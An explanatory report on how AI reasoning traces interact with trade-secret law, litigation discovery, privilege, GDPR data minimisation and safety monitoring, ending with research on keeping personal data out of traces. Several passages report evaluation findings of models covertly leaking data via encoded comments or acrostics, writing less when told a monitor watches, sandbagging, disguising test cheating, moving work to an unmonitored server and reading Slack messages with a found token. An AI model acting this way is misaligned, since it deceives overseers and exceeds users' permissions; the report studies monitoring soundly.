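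Operators have secrets in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. The restaurant booking service might tell its assistant to favour restaurants that pay a 12% commission and never to mention this. If the model restates the instruction in its reasoning trace and the app displays the trace, the user learns about the commission. The operator would struggle to argue that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret, since its own product displayed it. The operator would have a stronger case against a competitor that tricked the model into revealing the instructions. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used crafted prompts to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt.

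Trade secret law is little help with a leaked password, which the operator has to change anyway. The operator can avoid the problem by storing the password in the booking tool's software, which adds it after the model makes its request. The password then never enters the model's context, so the model can't repeat it.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

These duties restrict whom a lawyer or company may tell. Courts can still order the holder of a record to keep it and hand it over, as happened to OpenAI after *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper, later joined by other publishers, sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot had reproduced their articles.

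In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its logs. On 13 May, after the publishers argued that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of conversations, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, reasoning that some users might delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

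The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats and other data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

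Neither the preservation order nor the agreement mentions hidden traces, so it is unclear whether either covers them. A lawyer could argue that the phrase "all output log data" includes them, especially since OpenAI bills customers for hidden reasoning as output. But the publishers had asked for users' queries "paired with responses to those queries", which suggests that they wanted text that users had seen.

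### The order to hand over conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI removed identifying details and offered to search the sample for relevant conversations, but the publishers wanted the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that people use ChatGPT for intimate letters, immigration questions and personal finances.

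Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample in November 2025. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) states that by then Wang had also ordered the company to give the sample to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

Few of these conversations could have involved a hidden trace. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so only chats from the last few months of the period could have hidden traces. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a request for traces specifically.

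In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The order, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, also required the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details.

In a motion for sanctions against OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say the company had already used an AI tool to remove those details, making more than 19 billion redactions in the 20 million conversations, roughly a thousand in each. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations, and of continuing to delete some after the May 2025 order. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and routine legal practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs'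 Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

Traces would probably be harder to redact well. A tool can find a name or an account number, but a trace might identify someone through a series of guesses, none of which contains an identifier. Removing every guess could also leave the trace useless as evidence.

### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

Withholding evidence from a court requires a privilege; a duty of confidence alone isn't enough. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to get or give legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation.

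Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, lost both arguments over his conversations with Claude. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which his lawyers hadn't asked him to do. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave three reasons for denying attorney-client privilege to Heppner's conversations with Claude. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not communicated with Claude to obtain legal advice, although the judge found this point closer. Because no lawyer had told him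 to use Claude, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which Claude disclaims giving. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards couldn't make them privileged. The work product claim failed because his lawyers had not requested the documents and the documents did not reveal the lawyers' strategy. If Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by doing so.

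Rakoff suggested that the result might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then resemble a professional assisting the lawyer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including a lawyer's own use of AI, tools not available to the public, and providers with different privacy policies. It also contrasts the ruling with a Michigan decision about a litigant without a lawyer who used ChatGPT. In *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, published in the Israeli newspaper Globes in June, Gil (2026) reported another contrary result, in which a Texas court held that privilege protected a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

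In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call Rakoff's ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would lose the privilege too. The translator example is a good objection to the idea that sharing information with an AI company automatically destroys confidentiality, but it is less persuasive as a defence of Heppner, who wasn't using Claude to talk to his lawyers.

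Rakoff's opinion discusses Claude's inputs and outputs but not its hidden reasoning. Under his approach, the trace of an unprivileged conversation probably would not be privileged either. A trace from a lawyer's own use of AI is a harder case. It might contain a comparison of three defences and the reasons for rejecting two, which looks like the kind of thinking that the work product doctrine protects. An opponent could reply that the doctrine protects a lawyer's thoughts, not a model's. The lawyer's best answer is that the doctrine already covers work by a lawyer's agents, and that the trace reveals what the lawyer asked and why.

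### When a log becomes evidence

Courts have so far applied their ordinary rules on electronic records to AI prompts and outputs, according to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*. Lawyers are already drafting requests broad enough to include traces. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, gives an example request for "prompts, outputs, settings, and logs". NCBarBlog's *What Your Client Searches in AI Makes Headaches for Litigators* warns that intermediate drafts can count as evidence and that a search may extend to logs behind the visible chat.

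Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) advises companies to object to a discovery request unless the material bears directly on the dispute and the request is proportionate. A request for every trace that a company's agents have written should fail that test, but a request for the trace behind one disputed decision might well pass.

Traces can make awkward evidence because they include ideas that the model rejected. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, points out that logged reasoning contains speculation about named customers and drafts of actions that the company never took. An insurer's agent might write, "We could delay this claim until the deadline passes," and then pay the claim on time. A lawyer suing the insurer over other claims would quote that sentence. The insurer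 could reply that the trace shows the agent rejecting the idea, though neither side could be sure that the trace was faithful to the agent's actual reasoning.

An operator that logs traces is therefore creating records that could be used as evidence in court. A US company can generally delete records on a routine schedule until it reasonably expects a lawsuit. After that, it must keep whatever is relevant, and a court can penalise it if it doesn't. An operator that has always deleted traces after seven days is in a much better position than one that starts deleting them when a complaint arrives. An operator that uses a closed model may still have to produce traces, because an opponent could ask the court to make it obtain them from the provider.

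The law firm with two clients could face this problem if Brook sued over its supply contract. The firm would have to keep the trace that mentions Alder's takeover plan, and Brook's lawyers could request it. The firm would then have to protect Alder's secret while defending itself against Brook. Routinely deleting the trace soon after drafting the contract would have avoided this conflict, but it might also have destroyed the firm's best evidence that the agent had kept the secret out of Brook's contract.

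## Safety monitoring of whole traces and the duty to minimise data

AI providers face the same choice between deleting traces and keeping them as evidence, but for millions of customers. Their safety teams want to read whole traces for signs of misbehaviour, while data protection law allows providers to process only the personal data they need. How much they need depends on what traces can reveal to a monitor that other sources can't.

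### What a monitor learns from a trace

The tests that OpenAI used to compare monitors in December 2025 comprise 24 environments. In each one, a model performs a task, and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The researchers can check the monitor's answer against what actually happened. The environments fall into three types:

| Type of test | Set-up | Question for the monitor |
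|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint | Did the change influence the model's answer? |
| Process | The task has few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve | Which steps did the model take? |
| Outcome-property | Researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether code cheats its tests | Does the result have that property? |

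OpenAI scores monitors with a metric called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same metric, defines it as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and does not flag 95% of honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

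The metric weights both rates equally, which can hide a large difference in privacy. A monitor that catches 95% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones also scores 0.76, but it flags 20% of the honest runs instead of 5%, so it exposes four times as many innocent people to a closer look.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read traces outperformed those that saw only actions and final answers, and they gained more from extra thinking time. In a test of sycophancy, however, the traces revealed very little about why models told users what they wanted to hear.

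*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow each trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on hard problems. This supports OpenAI's finding that traces are informative, but the method doesn't compare traces with actions or test models that are trying to hide something.

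A developer can make monitoring easier by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer, which OpenAI found can roughly match a larger one. This uses more computing power and probably puts more private data in the traces.

### Newer models reveal less

Results from 2026 are less favourable to monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same suite. Monitors with access to traces still did substantially better than those limited to actions. But Astra's traces revealed less than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Monitors with access to both traces and actions also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

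Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from actions alone, though partly because it was clumsier. In one test, both models covertly leaked confidential quarterly figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

OpenAI also tested what happens when a model has a reason to hide its reasoning. Testers told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the testers also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less, and some successful attacks had no reasoning trace. A monitor that also had access to the actions still caught every attack.

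Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, was harder to catch. Testers told the models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The trace monitor caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths problems without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The time horizon is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves half the time. The institute saw this result as a likely reason for concern about future models. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more without writing. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

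These results show what Astra can do when testers push it, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results still affect the legal argument, because a provider that justifies reading private text on safety grounds should retest the safety benefit for each new model. That benefit may shrink while the intrusion stays the same.

### Safety as a legal purpose

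Under the GDPR, a company that monitors traces for its own safety purposes will often rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, recognise network and information security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

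"Safety" alone is probably too vague a purpose, because it could mean stopping a hacker, preventing an agent from deleting files, studying deception or collecting examples to train the next model. OpenAI is more specific about its misalignment monitor, which looks for signs that an agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes. Separate misuse monitors look for users who want dangerous help with biology or hacking.

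Stating these purposes separately makes it possible to check what data each one requires. A monitor judging whether an agent exceeded its instructions needs those instructions and the agent's behaviour, but usually not the user's name. To stop a person who spreads a harmful project over several conversations, the provider has to know which conversations belong to that person.

Health data raises a further problem, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. A program that scans a trace containing a diagnosis processes health data even if no person reads the trace. Article 9 has an exception for substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for the processing, so general safety monitoring has no obvious exception. Masking the diagnosis first would reduce the intrusion but not fully solve the legal problem, because the masking software would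 also process the diagnosis.

In a 2019 case about cameras in a Romanian apartment building (C-708/18), the EU Court of Justice said that the necessity test requires a judge to ask whether a less intrusive measure would reasonably achieve the same purpose just as effectively. The judge could consider, for instance, whether the cameras needed to run all day or whether they could obscure some areas. A provider can ask similar questions about which traces it reads, how much of each it reads, and how long it keeps them.

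### Whether a monitor needs the whole trace

Monitors can catch some kinds of misbehaviour from actions alone. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating even if the monitor could not see the reasoning trace. If an agent deletes a company's backups without permission, the record of the deletion shows what happened, and any medical history of the user in the trace would not help the monitor detect it.

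Actions reveal less about motives, and may not show, for example, whether the booking assistant chose a restaurant for the commission. Sandbagging poses the same difficulty, because a wrong answer could be deliberate or a mistake.

A provider can look for sandbagging in its own tests, which need no customer data, and this is a good reason not to search customers' traces for it. Tests aren't a complete substitute, though, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which was done by several models.

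Summaries would expose fewer details but are currently a poor replacement for whole traces. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks, and warned that this could undermine monitoring that depends on them. Even a complete set of summaries could mislead a monitor, because Panfilov and colleagues found that summaries often misrepresented the reasoning.

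A masked trace is more promising. If an agent finds a password and uses it without permission, the monitor doesn't need to see the password to detect the misuse. The masking software could write [password 1] each time the same password appears and [password 2] for a different one, so the monitor could still follow the agent's steps. Masking would interfere more with monitoring where the value itself matters. For example, if an agent sent one patient's records to another patient and both names became [patient], the monitor could miss the error.

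None of the three views that OpenAI gives its monitors is a masked trace, so its results don't show how much less the monitors would detect if traces were masked. A provider could measure this by giving the same monitor the original and masked versions of each trace and comparing the g-mean² scores. Under the GDPR, controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a provider that hasn't made this comparison has a weak basis for insisting on unmasked text.

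### Reading traces without keeping them

A monitor can read a trace as the model writes it, without anyone storing the trace afterwards. OpenAI introduced this kind of monitoring for customers' use of Astra in Codex (its coding agent), ChatGPT and the Responses API. The system reads the trace, the actions and the conversation while the agent works. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. Business customers can receive alerts for their own security teams to investigate.

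OpenAI says the system respects its zero-data-retention commitments. As a result, it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. The system still checks them, but it can't link them into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes.

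Storing every trace for a month therefore requires a reason beyond the need to stop an agent, such as investigating what went wrong or finding misuse that is visible only across many conversations.

### The case for keeping traces

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so a provider that checks only a sample will miss most of it. In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. It raised no flags at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

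Safety staff also cannot list every warning sign beforehand. In one test, Astra cheated on a coding task and described the workaround as normal code organisation. A search for words such as "cheat" would have missed it. When staff learn about a new trick, they may want to search older traces for it. Stored traces also help them find a user who divides a harmful project into steps that each look harmless.

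Privacy advocates can accept most of this argument without accepting routine storage. Rarity is a reason for a program to scan every trace once, but it doesn't require the provider to keep them all. To find patterns across conversations, the provider could keep a short risk record, such as "asked about disabling alarms, medium risk", and delete the text. But staff can't search these records for a warning sign that nobody knew to record, so the old text is more useful when a new trick is discovered.

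### The case against keeping traces

Almost everyone whose trace a provider stores has done nothing wrong. In 2014, the EU Court of Justice struck down a law that required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months (C-293/12), partly because the law covered people with no link to serious crime. The ruling concerned a law passed for the police, not a company's own monitoring. Unlike those records, traces include what people said and the model's guesses about them.

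Stored text also attracts new uses, such as the publishers' copyright case against OpenAI, and thieves, such as those whom Dragos detected.

A safety team could reply that monitoring also protects privacy. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission. Without monitoring, the people who wrote such messages might never learn that an agent had read them. This is a strong reason to scan traces, but a weaker reason to store traces in which the scan finds no problem, because stored copies create their own risk.

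### An invented month of monitoring

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from those attributed to OpenAI. Suppose a provider handles ten million traces a day, of which 20 contain serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 80% of these, or 16 a day. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless traces, or about 50,000 a day.

Suppose also that both systems keep traces for 30 days, but one keeps every trace and the other keeps only flagged ones. Assume that each flagged trace belongs to a different person and that staff read all the flagged traces. Under the system that keeps every trace, staff also open 20 earlier traces from the same user in 1% of false alarms, to check that nothing is wrong.

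| After 30 days | Store everything | Scan at once and keep only flagged traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in storage | 300 million | 1.5 million |
| Innocent people whose traces staff have read | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Innocent people's traces that staff have read | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |
| Missed serious cases that staff could still find | 120 | 0 |

Deleting unflagged traces cuts storage by a factor of 200, which greatly reduces what a thief could steal or a court could demand. But it barely changes how many innocent people's traces staff read, because that depends on the false alarm rate. Only about one flagged trace in 3,100 contains serious misbehaviour.

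To reduce the number of traces staff read, the provider could have a second program check each flag before a person sees it. If that program cleared 98% of the false alarms, staff would read 30,000 innocent people's traces in the month instead of 1.5 million. If it also wrongly cleared 10% of the flagged serious cases, staff would see 432 of the month's 600 serious cases instead of 480.

The threshold for human review can matter just as much. In OpenAI's replay, the monitor raised low-severity flags in 13.62% of Astra's tasks. At the same rates, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags and almost 1.4 million low-severity ones. Reading every flag would be far more intrusive than reading only the serious ones.

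Storing every trace gives staff a chance to find the 120 missed cases. But if they searched all 300 million traces with a new monitor that had the same false alarm rate, they would get another 1.5 million false alarms. For ordinary misbehaviour, such as an agent overstating its success, storing everything is hard to defend as proportionate. The argument for storage is stronger if one missed case could help someone build a biological weapon. Even then, the provider could keep only the traces that a program classifies as related to dangerous biology and delete the rest, such as those about restaurant bookings.

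### Designs that use less data

Having a program read traces first keeps most of them away from people, but an investigator who relies on it will miss what it misses. In one OpenAI test, Astra moved a model's work to an unmonitored server and described the change as a permitted test. A specialised monitor that saw the whole record did not flag it. Spot checks by people would rarely reveal such failures. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 traces would have only about a 2% chance of containing a serious case. Planting artificial cases would better measure what the program misses.

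The program can also gather more evidence about a suspicious trace by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI found that questions such as whether the model had done "something sketchy" made its behaviour easier to detect, and that the new trace gave the monitor more evidence than the model's reply did. The questions work while the original trace is still in the context, so the provider would need to ask them before deleting it. The follow-up trace may also repeat private details, and needs the same protection.

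If a provider deletes traces after seven days, investigators can study last night's incident but not the early steps of an attack that took a month. Deletion may also take longer than the policy suggests. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counts 205 violations of the right to erasure in the GDPR's first five years. It explains that copies can remain in logs, caches and backups, and that Google's cloud service may take up to 180 days to erase every copy. A provider could encrypt each day's traces with a separate key and destroy that key after a week, which would make every copy unreadable at once.

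Operators can keep a less detailed record after deleting the trace. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes basic records for all automated decisions, more context for a sample of those that exceed a risk threshold, and full records for high-stakes decisions. For machine-learning systems, the proposed format includes the inputs, authorisation and time of a decision, but not the model's internal reasoning. An investigator could establish what an agent did and who allowed it, but might never learn why the agent did it.

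Pseudonymised traces replace names and account numbers with codes. If each person keeps the same code, an investigator can still connect one person's conversations, but can't warn a victim or suspend an account until someone reverses the code. Other details in the traces may still identify the person. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, calls counting sensitive fields a naive measure of risk and describes tests that try to single out a person or match the data to another source. Keeping the same code for months helps investigators, but it also gives anyone trying to identify the person more details to combine.

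With separately held keys, the team that stores the traces can't read them alone. A privacy officer might hold the key and release it for one case at a time. This slows the investigation, which matters if an agent is still causing damage. If the customer holds the key, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing allows, the investigator may also need the cooperation of a suspect, who could withhold or destroy the key. Staff who receive only an alert's category and severity may struggle to tell a real attack from a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company planned to start introducing Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September 2026.

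Role-based access limits each employee to the traces their job requires. A specialist in hacking could open traces flagged for hacking, but not those flagged for self-harm. Investigators may miss connections between cases as a result. For example, the specialist might see a stolen password without knowing that a colleague in the fraud team was investigating the same account. A supervisor with wider access could make the connection, but that supervisor would be able to read almost everything.

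A log of who opened each trace, when and why adds little work for investigators beyond recording a reason. It discourages browsing and helps the provider answer a customer who asks whether anyone saw a diagnosis, but it doesn't reduce the number of traces investigators read. Solozobov describes logs in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes are detectable. Because nobody can remove an entry from such a log without detection, it should contain a case number and never the diagnosis. The provider can then delete the trace and still show who had read it.

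## Experiments in keeping private data out of the trace

If a trace never contains a diagnosis, nobody has to decide who may read the diagnosis or when to delete it from the trace. Researchers have tried to keep private data out of traces by methods ranging from changing the prompt to changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Fewer people can use the methods that require more access to the model's internals, and several of the methods make the model worse at its tasks.

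### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model to leave private data out, but results are mixed. In the booking test, most models almost never used the placeholders the prompt suggested. In the hospital records test, an added instruction barely changed the rate of hidden leaks. But in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report that a prompt raised the privacy scores of all five models they tested, and conclude that prompts work especially well for stronger models.

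The prompt was long and dealt almost entirely with privacy. It listed kinds of PII, from names to health details, and told the model to treat doubtful cases as PII. It also told the model to replace all PII with placeholders and to reason only with those. The test questions covered six situations, such as a record irrelevant to the question, a record that the task requires, and a user who claims authority or urgency to get the data. GPT-4o-mini rated the privacy of each trace from 0 to 100, and software calculated what share of the trace's tokens contained PII from the prompt.

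| Model | Privacy score, before and after the prompt | Share of trace tokens with PII, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.1 → 98.6 | 5.0% → 5.8% |
| Phi-4 | 84.6 → 99.0 | 12.1% → 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.6 → 97.1 | 8.2% → 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 → 79.9 | 3.0% → 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 60.2 → 80.2 | 6.8% → 7.6% |

The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because QwQ did badly in the booking test and well in this one. The prompts differed more. In the booking test, the advice on placeholders was one of several instructions, and the prompt then asked for a private value by name. Das and colleagues gave the model detailed rules for finding and replacing PII, and many of their questions didn't ask for PII.

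The studies also measured leaks differently. Green and colleagues counted a trace as leaking if it contained at least one real value. A 300-token trace that gives the user's age once, in one token, is a full leak in the booking test but scores only 0.3% on the token measure. QwQ's 4.1% would amount to about 14 tokens in a 350-token trace, enough for a name and an email address. Green and colleagues also gave every reasoning model the privacy instruction, so their results can't show whether it helped. Both studies could be right, because a forceful prompt can reduce the amount of private data in traces while many traces still contain some.

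The privacy scores of GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B improved even though their share of leaked tokens rose slightly. Trace length might explain this. If a prompt shortened a trace from 400 tokens to 100 and cut the leaked tokens from 20 to 6, the share would rise from 5% to 6% even though the trace exposed less. Das and colleagues consider the increases too small to matter and acknowledge that their software can misidentify PII.

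Models can also misunderstand what a placeholder is. When a user asked GPT-OSS-20B to write a staff announcement without personal identifiers, the model proposed in its trace to use the real email address in square brackets as a "placeholder".

The prompt lowered utility by at most 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, although it allowed the model to refuse politely when a task required PII. That loss is small enough to make the prompt worth using, but an operator shouldn't rely on it alone, because manipulative requests produced the most leakage with or without it, and an attacker can add instructions that contradict it.

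### Redaction after the model has reasoned

Green and colleagues' method, RANA, stands for "Reason, Anonymise, Answer". It doesn't depend on the model's obedience:

1. The model reasons as usual until it reaches the marker that ends its trace.
2. The software stops the model, and GPT-4o-mini searches the trace for personal data.
3. The software replaces each value it finds with a placeholder.
4. The model reads the edited trace and writes its answer.

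In the restaurant example, "The user has bipolar disorder" would become "The user has [diagnosis]" before the model wrote to the restaurant.

Across eight models in the booking test, utility fell by an average of 8.13 points and the privacy of the answers rose by 3.13. The privacy figure covers only the answers because redaction removes whatever the detector finds in the trace. Results varied widely between models. R1-Llama-70B lost 15 points of utility and gained 3 of privacy, while s1.1 lost 3 points of utility and gained 10 of privacy. Green and colleagues suspect that a trace full of placeholders makes a model more cautious in general, so it also withholds data it should share.

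Redaction had no effect on the privacy of QwQ's and DeepSeek-R1's answers. To find out why, the researchers tested whether each model takes the values in its answers from the prompt or from its trace. They gave the model a profile that listed the user's gender as "Female", let it reason, and then changed "Female" to "Woman" throughout the trace. An answer containing "Woman" would show that the model had used the trace, while "Female" would suggest that it had used the prompt. They did the same with two ways of writing a phone number, and also ran each test in reverse in case a model simply preferred one form.

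Most models relied more on the prompt than on the trace, which had the least influence on QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. If those two models share the user's age, they copy it from the profile, so it can still appear in the answer when the trace contains only a placeholder. Redaction still removes private data from their traces without much loss of utility. QwQ lost 2 points and DeepSeek-R1 gained 5. The test doesn't explain every case, since the privacy of s1's answers didn't change either, but its utility fell by 10 points.

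RANA removes a private value only after the model has written it, so an operator that displays or logs the trace as the model writes it would still expose the value. Das and colleagues also object that redaction creates a new weak point, because the redaction model has access to everything. An operator could reduce that risk by running the redaction model on its own servers instead of sending traces to an outside company.

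Customers of closed models can't use RANA, because they can't stop the model between its trace and its answer. They can instead clean the request before sending it. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites the user's request before passing it to an outside model. It reduced PII leakage to 7.5% and maintained 85.5% response quality. Removing a private value from the request also keeps it out of the hidden trace, because the outside model never receives it. This doesn't help when the task depends on the value, as when a patient asks about their own medication.

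### Choosing a detector

Redaction can remove only what the detector finds. *Safer Reasoning Traces* compared four kinds of detector on the output of its six models, using two different models as the judge:

| Detector | How it works | Share of sensitive tokens found | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Look for telltale characters, such as @ in an email address | 41% | 0.63 |
| Word-based classifier | Learns which words suggest that a text contains PII | 32% | 0.31 |
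| GLiNER2 | A small model that finds and labels names, numbers and similar details | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | A language model decides whether the text leaks PII | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | The same, with a more capable model | 85% | 0.74 |

The risk-weighted score rises when a detector finds leaks and falls when it raises false alarms. Credit card and social security numbers each have a weight of 9, five medium-risk types such as phone numbers each have a weight of 3, and names, sexes, job titles and employers each have a weight of 1. The two high-risk types account for 18 of the 37 points. A detector that missed every name, sex, job title and employer but was otherwise perfect would still score 0.89. This helps explain how GLiNER2 could have the best score while finding far fewer leaks than Claude Opus. For an operator that mainly wants to keep names out of its traces,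 the share of leaks found matters more.

No detector was best for every model. Claude Opus scored 0.998 on Llama's output but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's, where the simple rules scored highest, at 0.637. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning rewords PII in ways that detectors miss. GLiNER2 was the most consistent, never scoring below 0.619, so it is a reasonable default. The rules are easy to check and could supplement it for structured identifiers, but they cover only seven of the 11 PII types and can't recognise names.

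A judge can also leak data itself. Early versions repeated their instructions and wrote long replies, so the researchers restricted the judge to a short, fixed format. None of the 11 types is health data, so the comparison doesn't show which detector would catch the diagnosis in the booking trace. The comparison also covers only values copied from the prompt, not conclusions the model drew itself.

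### Steering the model's internal activations

Batra and colleagues tried to prevent leaks of private data before the model writes its first word. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. If the activations that precede a trace with a leak differ from those that precede a trace without one, software can shift the model's activations towards the leak-free pattern.

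Their method, SALT, records the activations at the last token of each prompt and averages them separately for prompts that led to leaks (μ_leak) and prompts that didn't (μ_clean). The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a steering direction:

v = (μ_leak − μ_clean) / ‖μ_leak − μ_clean‖

When a new prompt arrives, the software changes the activation h in the model's final layer to

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the steering. Because v points towards leaking, a negative λ steers the model away from it. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it requires no retraining.

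The researchers used 15% of the booking test to calculate v, another 15% to choose λ, and the remaining 2,912 prompts to test the result.

| Model | Traces that leaked | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% → 59.5% | 0.812 → 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% → 31.6% | 0.758 → 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% → 5.3% | 0.106 → 0.109 |

The paper emphasises relative reductions in leak rates of 18.2%, 17.9% and 31.2%, which correspond to absolute drops of 13.2, 6.9 and 2.4 percentage points. The largest relative reduction, for the DeepSeek model, is the least useful because that model seldom leaked and seldom did the task properly. QwQ had the largest absolute reduction, with no loss of utility, but it still leaked in about six of every ten traces.

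The steering direction came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so the results don't show whether it would work on a hospital's records or a law firm's files. The researchers steered only the last layer, but they found the strongest differences between leaking and clean prompts a few layers earlier, so steering there might work better.

### Fine-tuning on clean traces

Das and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning. They built PII-CoT-Bench, a set of 350 medical and financial examples, each with a question, an answer and a reasoning trace that contains no private details. In one example, the user asks for a patient's address and insurance number. The trace refers to these only as "protected personal identifying information" and includes a decision to refuse.

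The researchers trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. The share of trace tokens containing PII fell from 5.0% to 0.06% in GPT-OSS-20B, from 6.8% to 1.5% in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, from 3.0% to 0.8% in Llama and from 12.1% to 1.3% in Phi-4. The figure for QwQ must be an error, because the reported reduction is larger than the starting rate. Utility fell by at most 3.3 points.

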